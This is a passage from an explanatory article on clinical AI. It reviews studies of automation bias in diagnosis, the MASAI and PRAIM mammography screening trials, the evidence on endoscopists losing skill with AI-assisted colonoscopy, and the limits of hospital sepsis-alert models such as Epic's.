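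Rosbach and colleagues also measured anchoring, the pull that a number exerts on a person's own estimate. They fitted the aided estimate as a weighted sum:

aided estimate ≈ 0.55 × the expert's earlier estimate + 0.44 × the AI's estimate + a constant

Leaving the constant aside, an expert who first said 20% and then saw the AI's 40% would end up at about 29%, on the other side of the threshold. Such a shift can be reasonable, because averaging two independent estimates usually gives a better one, and it makes sense to give roughly equal weight to an adviser as good as oneself. But the experts also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was poor, although by less. The 0.44 probably overstates the AI's influence. An expert's second estimate and the AI's estimate both tend to follow the true value, so the formula would give the AI some weight even if the expert had ignored it.

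Time pressure raised the weight experts gave the AI from 0.41 to 0.48. There were 19 harmful changes in each condition, but those made under time pressure ended further from the truth, by an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 19 without it. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

### Readers who answer first

In an experiment by Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), reported in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, 223 dermatologists each judged 24 photographs of skin lesions by setting a slider between "definitely benign" and "definitely malignant". They then saw advice from a simulated AI and could move the slider again. They knew that the AI was about 80% accurate, and it was wrong on five of the 24 photographs.

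They hardly moved. Average accuracy rose by one percentage point, to 65%. Copying the AI every time would have given 79%. The cases in which the dermatologist and the AI disagreed show where the benefit went:

| First answer and AI advice | Cases | What the dermatologists did |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist wrong, AI right | 1,384 | Corrected the answer in 139 (10%) |
| Dermatologist right, AI wrong | 569 | Kept the right answer in 487 (86%), gave it up in 82 |

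Automation bias turned 82 of these dermatologists' correct answers into wrong ones. About 15 times as many wrong answers, 1,245, went uncorrected because the dermatologists ignored good advice. More experienced dermatologists relied on the AI less, which protected them from its errors but also kept them from discovering their own. Experience made no detectable difference to how much dermatologists benefited from the AI overall.

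The scoring exaggerates this stubbornness a little, because an answer near the middle of the slider counted as wrong whichever way it leaned. A dermatologist who moved from 45 to 55 on a malignant lesion had followed some of the AI's advice but was still marked wrong. Küper and colleagues also gave participants no patient history and no explanation for the AI's suggestion, so someone who disagreed had little besides the same photograph to reconsider.

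Radiographers, the staff who take X-ray images, changed their minds more often. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) gave 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers three examinations each of arms or hands, drawn from a set of 21. Participants first judged the images without AI help, then saw a heat map (a coloured overlay of the areas that had most influenced the AI), and finally saw the AI's diagnosis and percentage confidence. The AI had done well on its developers' test images but was right on only 12 of the 21 hospital examinations.

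After seeing the AI's diagnosis, students reported changing their minds in 32.7% of cases and qualified radiographers in 19.3%. When the AI was right, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points over the unaided reading. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 points among the students. The AI was poor but still raised overall accuracy from 52% to 61%, partly because the unaided readers did barely better than chance. Over 40% of them were using a phone, which hospitals don't use to diagnose fractures. Trust in AI, on a scale of 0 to 5, fell by 0.7 in both groups over the study, so participants had noticed that something was wrong with it.

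Emergency doctors in Turkey accepted advice much more readily. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) showed 231 doctors 20 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. After each answer, the doctors saw the same image with the software's output and decided whether to order a CT scan to settle the diagnosis. Doctors had missed trapped air in 339 readings, and in 211 of these (62%) they ordered a scan after the software marked the spot. The researchers used only images on which the software was correct, so the experiment can't show how many needless scans false marks would cause.

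### Why the results differ

| Experiment | When readers saw the AI | Share of AI outputs that were wrong | What happened when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | While reading | 12 of 40 | Readers chose the correct category in 20% to 46% of cases |
| Chen's team, as reported by AuntMinnie | While reading | 28 of 60 | Sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% on cancers the AI had missed |
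| Rosbach and colleagues | While reading | About half had sizeable errors | 38 correct judgements overturned in 560 estimates |
| Küper and colleagues | After a first answer | 5 of 24 | 82 of 569 correct answers given up |
| Rainey and colleagues | After a first answer | 9 of 21 | Accuracy fell by 4.8 points |

Readers did worst when they could see the AI's output while forming their judgement. Those who answered first were misled less by its errors, which fits the idea that people defend an answer once they have recorded it. However, none of these experiments compared the two orders directly, and they differ in many other ways, including how they counted errors. Küper's result also shows a drawback of reading first. The dermatologists resisted bad advice mainly because they resisted nearly all advice, including advice that was correct.

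The Turkish emergency doctors took up 62% of the software's corrections and the German dermatologists 10%. Order cannot explain the difference, since both groups answered first. A more likely reason is that the emergency doctors could act on the mark without accepting that it was right, because a scan would settle the question, while the dermatologists had to replace their own diagnosis with the machine's. A mark also shows the doctor where to look again, which a percentage for a whole lesion does not, leaving her with nothing to check.

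The readers' earlier experience with the AI also differed. Dratsch's radiologists had just seen it get ten mammograms right, while Rainey's participants saw it fail within three examinations. But in all four experiments that compared readers by experience, the less experienced followed the AI more. This is a problem for hospitals that hope AI will make up for a shortage of experienced staff, because the people who would rely on it most are the least able to tell when it is wrong.

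### What happened in actual screening

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) identifies the software as Transpara 1.7.0. The software gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the score determined whether one radiologist read the images (scores of 1 to 9) or two did (a score of 10). Because at least one radiologist read every mammogram, the AI never cleared a woman on its own.

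| Result | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The number of readings fell by 44%, close to the 50% reduction from dropping the second reader altogether. Interval cancers are found between screening rounds, or within two years of the last round, because screening missed them or they were not yet visible. They were the trial's main outcome because a screening method can find more cancers and still miss the dangerous ones.

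The trial showed that replacing most second readings with AI did not raise interval cancers by more than 20%, the margin its designers had set. It did not prove a reduction, although several headlines announced that AI had cut interval cancers by 12%. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, but chance could easily produce a difference of 11. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, whose upper limit is just inside the 20% margin.

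Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, or 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55) in the AI group. It was higher with AI mostly because screening found an extra 1.4 cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. So most of the extra cancers would probably not have surfaced within two years. Some are tumours caught early, which may save lives later. Others may be cancers that would never have harmed the woman, and finding those raises sensitivity just as much. As Sánchez notes, the trial measured neither deaths from breast cancer nor overdiagnosis. Encouragingly, sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for cancers still confined to the milk ducts, which are more often suspected of being overdiagnosed.

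In the German PRAIM study, two radiologists still read every mammogram. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann et al., 2025) reports results for 463,094 women at 12 screening sites. The radiologists could choose for each examination whether to use the AI, which labelled some mammograms as normal. If a radiologist judged an image unsuspicious but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted her to look again. This combines two of the orders described above, since the "normal" label appears before she reads the image and the alert appears only after she has decided.

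Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women for further tests (37.4 against 38.3 per 1,000). Because the radiologists chose when to use the software, the two groups of women may have differed in ways that the statistical adjustments missed. The paper also gives no figures on interval cancers. It is weaker evidence than MASAI on whether AI improves screening, but it shows a similar gain in everyday use, with a different product and with radiologists doing more of the reading.

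AI can help in screening even though it misleads readers badly in the laboratory, mainly because the laboratory studies contain so many AI errors. Chen's team measured a 32-point fall in sensitivity on cancers the software had missed. If the software misses one cancer in ten in practice, that fall lowers overall sensitivity by 3.2 points. Overall sensitivity still rises if the software raises the readers' sensitivity on the other nine cancers in ten by more than 3.6 points.

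The harm remains for women whose cancers the software misses. In MASAI, these women would usually have had a low score and therefore only one reader, when a second might have helped. The trial's averages don't show how well those readers did on these women's images. The averages also come from radiologists who had learned to read without AI, and whether long use of AI weakens that skill is a separate question.

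### Whether explanations help readers reject mistakes

Readers might accept less wrong output if the software showed them how it reached its answer. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 hospital clinicians in the United States. The clinicians used written case histories and chest X-rays to judge whether patients with sudden breathing failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some saw only the AI's predictions, and others also saw heat maps meant to explain them. In some cases the researchers used a deliberately biased AI, which might predict pneumonia because a patient was old, and its heat maps highlighted irrelevant parts of the image.

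Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A good AI raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them. The biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them, and the 2.2-point gap between those drops could be due to chance. The heat maps showed that the biased AI was relying on the wrong parts of the images, but most clinicians did not act on this.

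Newer results on AI explanations are no better. In the radiography experiment, accuracy on images with a fracture or other abnormality fell from 66% to 58% after participants saw the heat map, then rose to 72% after they saw the diagnosis. Rainey and colleagues always showed the heat map first, so the two effects can't be completely separated, but the heat map alone clearly did not help with these images. The pathologists in the 2026 experiment could see which cells the AI had detected, along with example images meant to explain its reasoning, and still gave up 38 correct judgements. Küper and colleagues cite an experiment by Chanda and colleagues in which explanations did not improve dermatologists' accuracy beyond the gain from AI advice alone.

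Other remedies try to adjust how much the reader trusts the output. In comments published by the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reaches its results and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Showing a probability helps only if it is low when the software is wrong, and the AI in the radiography experiment gave one of its incorrect diagnoses a confidence of 99.3%. Teaching has limits too. In one trial in Sánchez's review, wrong advice misled doctors even though they had been trained in AI, much as a plain warning failed to protect Skitka's students.

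A heat map shows which parts of an image the software based its diagnosis on, so a reader can reject a diagnosis based on the wrong part. The map is less useful when the software uses the right part but classifies it wrongly. When the software misses a tumour, as it did in the 14 cases where Chen's readers did worst, the map may not draw attention to it.

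## Colonoscopy and the question of lost skill

The mammography trials could not show whether radiologists who use AI for years become worse at reading images without it. The best-known evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel. In 2025, researchers reported that after AI was introduced in their clinics, experienced doctors in Poland found precancerous growths in fewer patients when working without it than they had before. However, the doctors' patients and workload changed at about the same time, and later studies have not found the same fall.

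### A box on live video

An endoscopist, the doctor who performs the examination, pushes the tube to the far end of the bowel and then draws it back slowly while she inspects the lining on a monitor. She looks for polyps, which are growths on the lining, and especially for adenomas, the kind that can turn into cancer. She can usually remove them during the examination.

Computer-aided detection adds a device between the camera and the monitor. In the system described in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a neural network examines the live video for shapes and structures typical of polyps, and a green box appears around anything suspicious. The software does part of the analysis, but the endoscopist decides whether the box contains a polyp and whether to remove it, and she carries out any removal.

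A single colonoscopy misses about 26% of adenomas. Folds of the bowel hide some of them, and others appear on the monitor but the endoscopist doesn't recognise them. Software that draws a box around suspected adenomas can help only with those that appear on the monitor.

Hospitals cannot count the adenomas that an endoscopist misses, so they measure her adenoma detection rate, which is the share of her colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma. Finding five adenomas in one patient counts the same as finding one. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later, and guidelines recommend a rate of at least 25%. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials, in which the rate was 44.7% with computer-aided detection and 36.7% without it.

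### The fall at four Polish centres

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced the software in late 2021. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. The centres were taking part in a trial, so the software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others.

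The researchers compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI, some from the three months before the software arrived and the rest from days in the following three months when it was off. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the software arrived, to give the endoscopists time to get used to it.

| Period | Software | Colonoscopies | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|---|
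| Before AI arrived | None | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| After AI arrived | Off | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| After AI arrived | On | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The odds of finding an adenoma unaided were 31% lower after AI was introduced (adjusted odds ratio 0.69, 0.53 to 0.89), allowing for differences between endoscopists and for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms such as bleeding.

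The rate fell at all four centres, but not evenly among the endoscopists. The five women's rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. The five women therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the overall fall. The rate also fell furthest at the two centres where it started highest. In UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, the gastroenterologist Shazia Siddique takes this to mean that the best performers have the most to lose. Budzyń and colleagues suggest it could instead be regression to the mean, in which a group picked out for an unusually high rate in one period tends to have a more ordinary one in the next, whatever happens in between.

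### What else changed that winter

Because this was a before-and-after comparison, anything else that changed between autumn 2021 and early 2022 could have caused the fall. In the second period, more patients were men (45%, up from 38%) and more had sedation. Budzyń and colleagues argue that both changes would normally raise detection, which makes the fall more striking. But the median age also dropped from 62 to 59, and the endoscopists found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and in 15% of younger ones. The statistical analysis adjusted for age only by dividing patients into those two groups, and the researchers did not know why doctors had referred 37% of the patients. Zhou adds that the paper leaves unclear whether patients in the second period were assigned at random to colonoscopy without AI.

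The workload changed much more. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to examine patients from their waiting lists. The same endoscopists performed 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second. They may have hurried, or the patients from the waiting lists may have had fewer adenomas. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out the increase in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* when the paper came out. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge it as a possible confounder. They had no data on how long each endoscopist spent withdrawing the tube, which would have shown whether they hurried.

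With AI in use, the detection rate was 25.3%, lower than before anyone used the software, but this doesn't show whether the patients or the endoscopists had changed. An earlier trial of the same product had found a relative gain of about 20%. If the second period's patients simply had fewer adenomas, and 22.4% was a normal unaided rate for them, the same gain would have brought the rate to about 27%, not far from the 25.3% observed. If the endoscopists had become less attentive, the software may have made up for part of the loss. Budzyń and colleagues favour the second explanation, and suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because it had already made the endoscopists in their control groups worse. Zhou replies that nobody can judge this without checking whether the control endoscopists in each trial had been using AI.

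Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues chose a short window because they expected experienced endoscopists' skills to drift little in that time. The same reasoning makes it unlikely that AI wiped out their ability to recognise an adenoma. If AI caused the fall, a change in attention or habit is more plausible, and that might reverse quickly. Centrum.cz's *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí* reports that Romańczyk told an interviewer the team could not tell whether the endoscopists saw less or did the examination differently. The team had not tested whether the decline was reversible.

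### The letters and the reply

In December 2025 the journal published letters about the paper. In one with the same title as the paper, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the fall but object to calling it simply a loss. They distinguish automation bias, a misjudgement in the moment, from "skill reallocation", in which people practise a task less because a tool does it reliably and put the effort elsewhere. An endoscopist might spend less attention on scanning each frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel. This is possible, but if the Polish endoscopists had redirected their effort, some of the benefit should have shown up in the number of adenomas they found, with or without the software.

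In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov raised two further worries. An eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues found that endoscopists moved their eyes less over the image when the software was running, which suggests they were waiting for boxes instead of searching. The Polish detection rate left out sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that are hard to see and can also lead to cancer. A third correspondent, Kyle Lam, asked about less experienced endoscopists.

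Budzyń, Romańczyk and their co-author Yuichi Mori agreed with much of this. They thought the effect might be larger for serrated lesions, which take more mental effort to detect, and said there was little evidence on inexperienced endoscopists. They called their own study "hypothesis-generating" and said trials were needed to establish whether the effect was real.

### Studies that found no decline

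Mori also took part in a Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The six experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before they had the software, 26.7% while they used it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven inexperienced endoscopists, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and was 36.3% afterwards. Almost all of the gain that remained after the software was removed disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between the endoscopists, some of whom performed few examinations in the last phase.

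Both results can be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the effect may fade once the software is gone. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps under 5 mm, which may be what the Polish endoscopists missed. The experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. Experts did benefit from the same product in the Danish trial *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, where their detection rate was 59.9% with it and 47.3% without.

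Okumura and colleagues followed endoscopists at one Japanese centre for three years and compared more than 4,700 colonoscopies with and without AI, matched for similar patients. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), unaided detection did not decline. Endoscopists who started with a detection rate of 25% or more improved even without the software, and the others neither improved nor got worse. The editorial contrasts this with the fall in Poland, which it says occurred mainly among less experienced endoscopists, but all the Polish endoscopists were highly experienced. It also notes that the Japanese team included developers of the software.

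Henry and East point out in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) that, in the same data, the rate of invasive cancer was more than twice as high in the group examined without AI. They suspect that the boxes draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese team answers that there were only 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, and that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, too large for a box to make much difference. They think the patients more likely differed in ways the matching had missed. That defence is reasonable, but it also weakens their main result, because hidden differences that could double the cancer rate could also conceal a modest loss of skill.

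AI may even help trainees. Orzeszko and colleagues compared three Polish endoscopists trained with the software and three trained without it, over the first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies each performed after training. The detection rate was 35.5% in the first group and 30.3% in the second. The AI-trained endoscopists also seem to have taken about a minute longer to withdraw the tube, although 38% of those times were missing. Perhaps they had learned to look carefully because boxes appeared often during training. The difference in detection rates is statistically solid across 6,000 patients, but with three endoscopists in each group it could easily reflect the individuals rather than their training.

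### Whether finding more adenomas prevents cancer

How much the six-point fall matters depends on which adenomas the Polish endoscopists stopped finding. They found about as many advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, after AI arrived (0.063 per colonoscopy) as before (0.062), and they found cancer in eight patients after and six before. These numbers are small, but they suggest that much of the fall was in small growths, most of which would never have become dangerous.

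The same doubt applies to the benefits of AI. Detection rates predict cancer partly because a high rate is a sign of a careful endoscopist. Software that draws boxes around tiny adenomas can raise the rate without making anyone more careful. According to a 2026 editorial on a Taiwanese trial of 1,457 patients, excerpted by France's Institut national du cancer, it is uncertain whether each extra point of detection prevents a proportional amount of cancer, especially where detection is already high. The American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) made no recommendation for or against the software in 2025 for the same reason. Its panel estimated that the software would prevent 11 cancers and two deaths per 10,000 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AGA Guideline Paradox*, but had very little confidence in the evidence.

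The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI-assisted colonoscopy reduces bowel cancers or deaths. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Linked to Higher Adenoma Detection and Lower Interval CRC* reports an analysis of more than three million American colonoscopies that found fewer cancers between examinations in 2022–2025 than in 2015–2019. But the analysis compared two periods rather than patients examined with and without AI, and much else in colonoscopy changed over those years.

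### The endoscopist as a fallback

A hospital that expects its endoscopists to work without the software when it fails will probably assume that they are as skilled as they were before they started using it. If the Polish result is correct and AI caused the decline, they would miss adenomas in about 60 more patients per 1,000 while the software was off.

The overall effect would depend on how often the AI was used. If AI raised detection by eight percentage points when it was on, as in the pooled trials, and lowered it by six when it was off, a clinic's detection rate would rise as long as the software ran in more than 43% of examinations. In Poland it ran in 53%, but the combined detection rate fell from 28.4% to 24% in the second period, so the assumed gain did not appear there.

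Endoscopists need to rely on their own eyes in every examination with AI, not only when the system is down, because they have to spot the polyps that the software doesn't mark. Budzyń and colleagues did not measure how well their endoscopists did this. The out-of-the-loop problem should be milder in colonoscopy than in a control room, since endoscopists still steer the camera, study the image and remove the polyps themselves.

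Some doctors doubt that the lost skill would matter. Robert Wachter of the University of California, San Francisco, told Rosenbluth, in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, that new technology has often made old skills obsolete without harm, as the stethoscope did with earlier ways of examining the heart and lungs. Omer Ahmad, a London gastroenterologist, answered that people need to supervise AI for as long as it is in use, because its performance can change as conditions become less like those in its training data. Ahmad's argument is stronger for this software, because a supervisor who can no longer find polyps unaided cannot tell when the software starts to miss them.

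Doctors most often propose regular practice with the software off as a remedy. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods of routine work or simulation without it, Levartovsky and Kopylov want such sessions for trainees, and Siddique suggests them for high performers. None of them cites a trial that tested the idea. The Polish endoscopists already worked without the software in 47% of their examinations in the second period, and detection fell in those examinations. If AI caused the decline, this unaided practice was not enough to prevent it. Practice with feedback on missed polyps might work better, but it is also untested. In *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), Mori said that there is no established solution.

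van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to track detection with and without AI as separate figures. This would work for a large centre but hardly for one endoscopist. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 unaided examinations from each period, and the Polish endoscopists averaged about 42 before AI arrived and 34 after. A hospital that waited for proof about one person could wait for years.

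## Sepsis alerts in hospitals

A sepsis alert prompts staff to treat a condition that no single test confirms, and it may concern a patient whom nobody is watching. Detection software in colonoscopy, by contrast, marks something on a screen that the doctor is already watching. Hundreds of American hospitals use sepsis alerts for adult patients. Independent researchers found that the first version of one widely used model missed most cases, and that its predictions from before doctors had begun to act were no better than chance. A revised version does better, though most of its alerts are still false. Some hospitals have made one person responsible for answering each alert, and several of these hospitals report faster treatment.

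### From the patient's record to a treatment bundle

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's disordered response to an infection. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024). *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. But the early signs, such as fever, a fast pulse and confusion, also occur in patients without sepsis who are recovering from surgery.

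A prediction model uses the vital signs, laboratory results, drugs and nursing assessments that staff and equipment enter in the electronic record. About every 15 minutes, the model turns these entries into a score from 0 to 100. The score ranks patients by risk, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of sepsis. Each hospital chooses a threshold, and a score above it triggers an alert to a nurse or doctor.

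If the doctor agrees that the patient may have sepsis, she starts a bundle, a set of steps with time limits. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) describes SEP-1, the bundle on which American hospitals report their performance. Staff measure lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. They take blood cultures to look for bacteria, then give broad-spectrum antibiotics. Patients with low blood pressure or high lactate also get 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight, or 2.1 litres for someone weighing 70 kg.

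The large volume of fluid used to treat sepsis can harm a patient with a weak heart, and unnecessary antibiotics carry risks too. A doctor who follows a false sepsis alert without examining the patient can therefore harm him as well as waste time. She may know that his fast pulse began when he got out of bed, or that low blood pressure is normal for him.

To judge whether an alert came early, researchers need to know when the sepsis began. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study in which staff reviewing the same records agreed on the starting time in only 36% of cases.

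### What a nurse saw per 100 alerts

Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic records, released its sepsis model in 2018. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%. The model triggered an alert in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. Its sensitivity was 33%, its specificity 83% and its positive predictive value 12%.

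For every 100 patients who triggered an alert, a nurse would therefore find about 12 with sepsis. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to most of those 12. Wong and colleagues counted only 183 flagged patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, fewer than three per 100 flagged. Staff had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, and 38 to find one whose treatment the alert might have sped up.

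Even a ratio of 38 to 1 could be worthwhile if each check took a minute and the alert saved the one patient's life, but checks take longer than that on a busy ward. Repeated false alerts also cause alert fatigue, in which staff respond more slowly or stop responding. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a positive predictive value of 60% might be a reasonable compromise. That is very hard to reach because so few patients have sepsis, as explained in the earlier base-rate calculation.

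Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first Covid-19 patient, because nurses reported receiving too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* offers two possible explanations. The new disease may have made the model less accurate, or the alerts may have been accurate but too numerous for an overstretched staff. A hospital would need to retrain the model in the first case, and add staff or raise the alert threshold in the second.

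Epic disputed the 2021 findings, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic had reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, while the Michigan team found 0.63. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so random scoring would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1.

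Part of the gap came from how sepsis was defined. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise. Hospitals assign these codes when someone has diagnosed or treated the condition, so a model can match them well by detecting that treatment has begun.

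### How a score can pick up a doctor's suspicion

Suppose a doctor sees at 1 pm that a patient is shivering and confused, suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture. At 1.15 pm the model recalculates the patient's score from the record, which now includes the order. Patients with culture orders develop sepsis more often than others, so the score rises above the threshold. A nurse receives an alert and calls the doctor, who already suspects sepsis. At 5 pm the patient's test results meet the formal criteria for sepsis. Evaluators who compared the time of the alert with the time the patient met the criteria would count almost four hours of warning, although the alert came 15 minutes after the doctor had acted.

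The culture order was in the record at 1.15 pm and does predict sepsis, so this is not a programming error. Removing culture orders from the inputs would only partly solve the problem, because a worried doctor or nurse also measures the patient's temperature and blood pressure more often, and those extra measurements would still reflect their concern.

Kamran and colleagues tested how much of the Epic model's performance depended on such information. They examined 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and noted when doctors first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. They then evaluated the model three times, each time discarding more of the later scores.

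| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model ranks patients no better than chance. In 85% of sepsis cases, the first sign of treatment came before the patient met the formal criteria, so for most patients the last row covers the period when staff could have learned something new from an alert. Performance fell most when the researchers excluded scores recorded after a blood culture order, which doctors tend to place when their suspicion is strong.

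The fall also has other causes. Early in a stay the record holds less information, which makes prediction harder for any model. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, without any orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's AUC fell by 0.15 and the comparison model's by 0.09, so more than half of the Epic model's loss may have come from the shortage of early data rather than from its use of doctors' actions.

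The scoring method may also have lowered both models' results, because Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score in the period. Patients without sepsis typically stayed for more than three days, while those with it typically met the criteria within five hours. Patients without sepsis therefore had far more chances to get one high score, which could explain why the Epic model's result was slightly below 0.5, the result expected from chance. The conclusion that the Epic model gave little useful early warning still looks sound, because its sensitivity before treatment was only 20%.

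Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, express the problem in terms of conditional information, which measures how much a new fact reduces the uncertainty of someone who already knows certain other facts. They start with an equation for how a doctor's suspicion reaches the model through an order:

P(order | sepsis) − P(order | no sepsis) = [P(order | suspicion) − P(order | no suspicion)] × [P(suspicion | sepsis) − P(suspicion | no sepsis)]

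The equation assumes that the order depends on the patient's condition only through the doctor's suspicion and the rest of the record. If doctors' suspicions are related to sepsis, and their orders are related to their suspicions, the orders will help a model predict sepsis.

Suppose that 5% of patients in a hypothetical hospital have sepsis. Doctors suspect it in 80% of those patients and in 10% of the others. They order a culture for 90% of the patients they suspect and 5% of those they don't. Cultures then go to 73% of the patients with sepsis and 13.5% of those without. This 59.5-point difference is the 70-point gap in suspicion multiplied by the 85-point gap in ordering. A model given only the fact that a culture was ordered would raise its estimate of the patient's risk from 5% to 22%, so the order improves its prediction.

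The doctor who ordered the culture learns nothing from the model's score. Among patients she suspects of having sepsis, 30% have it, whether or not she has ordered the culture. The model's 22% is a less precise version of what she already thought. Yang and colleagues prove more generally that, under the same assumption, a score adds no information for someone who already knows the doctor's suspicion and the model's other inputs.

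Alerts can still be useful despite this result, because few people on a ward know both what the doctor suspects and what the patient's readings show. A doctor may suspect sepsis without having seen that the patient's blood pressure has fallen gradually all night, and the nurse on the next shift may not know what the doctor suspects. Yang and colleagues accept that passing on an existing judgement can be valuable. A score that does this could remind a team to finish what one member has started, but it should not be counted as early detection. The paper analyses no patient data, so it shows how a model can depend on clinicians' actions without measuring how much any particular model does. As evidence that information about those actions can be powerful, Yang and colleagues cite a study of about 42.9 million hospital stays, in which models using only administrative data and the care team's activity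 performed almost as well as published models that used the full record.

They also separate two kinds of lead time:

lead over the recorded event = lead over the clinician + the clinician's lead over the recorded event

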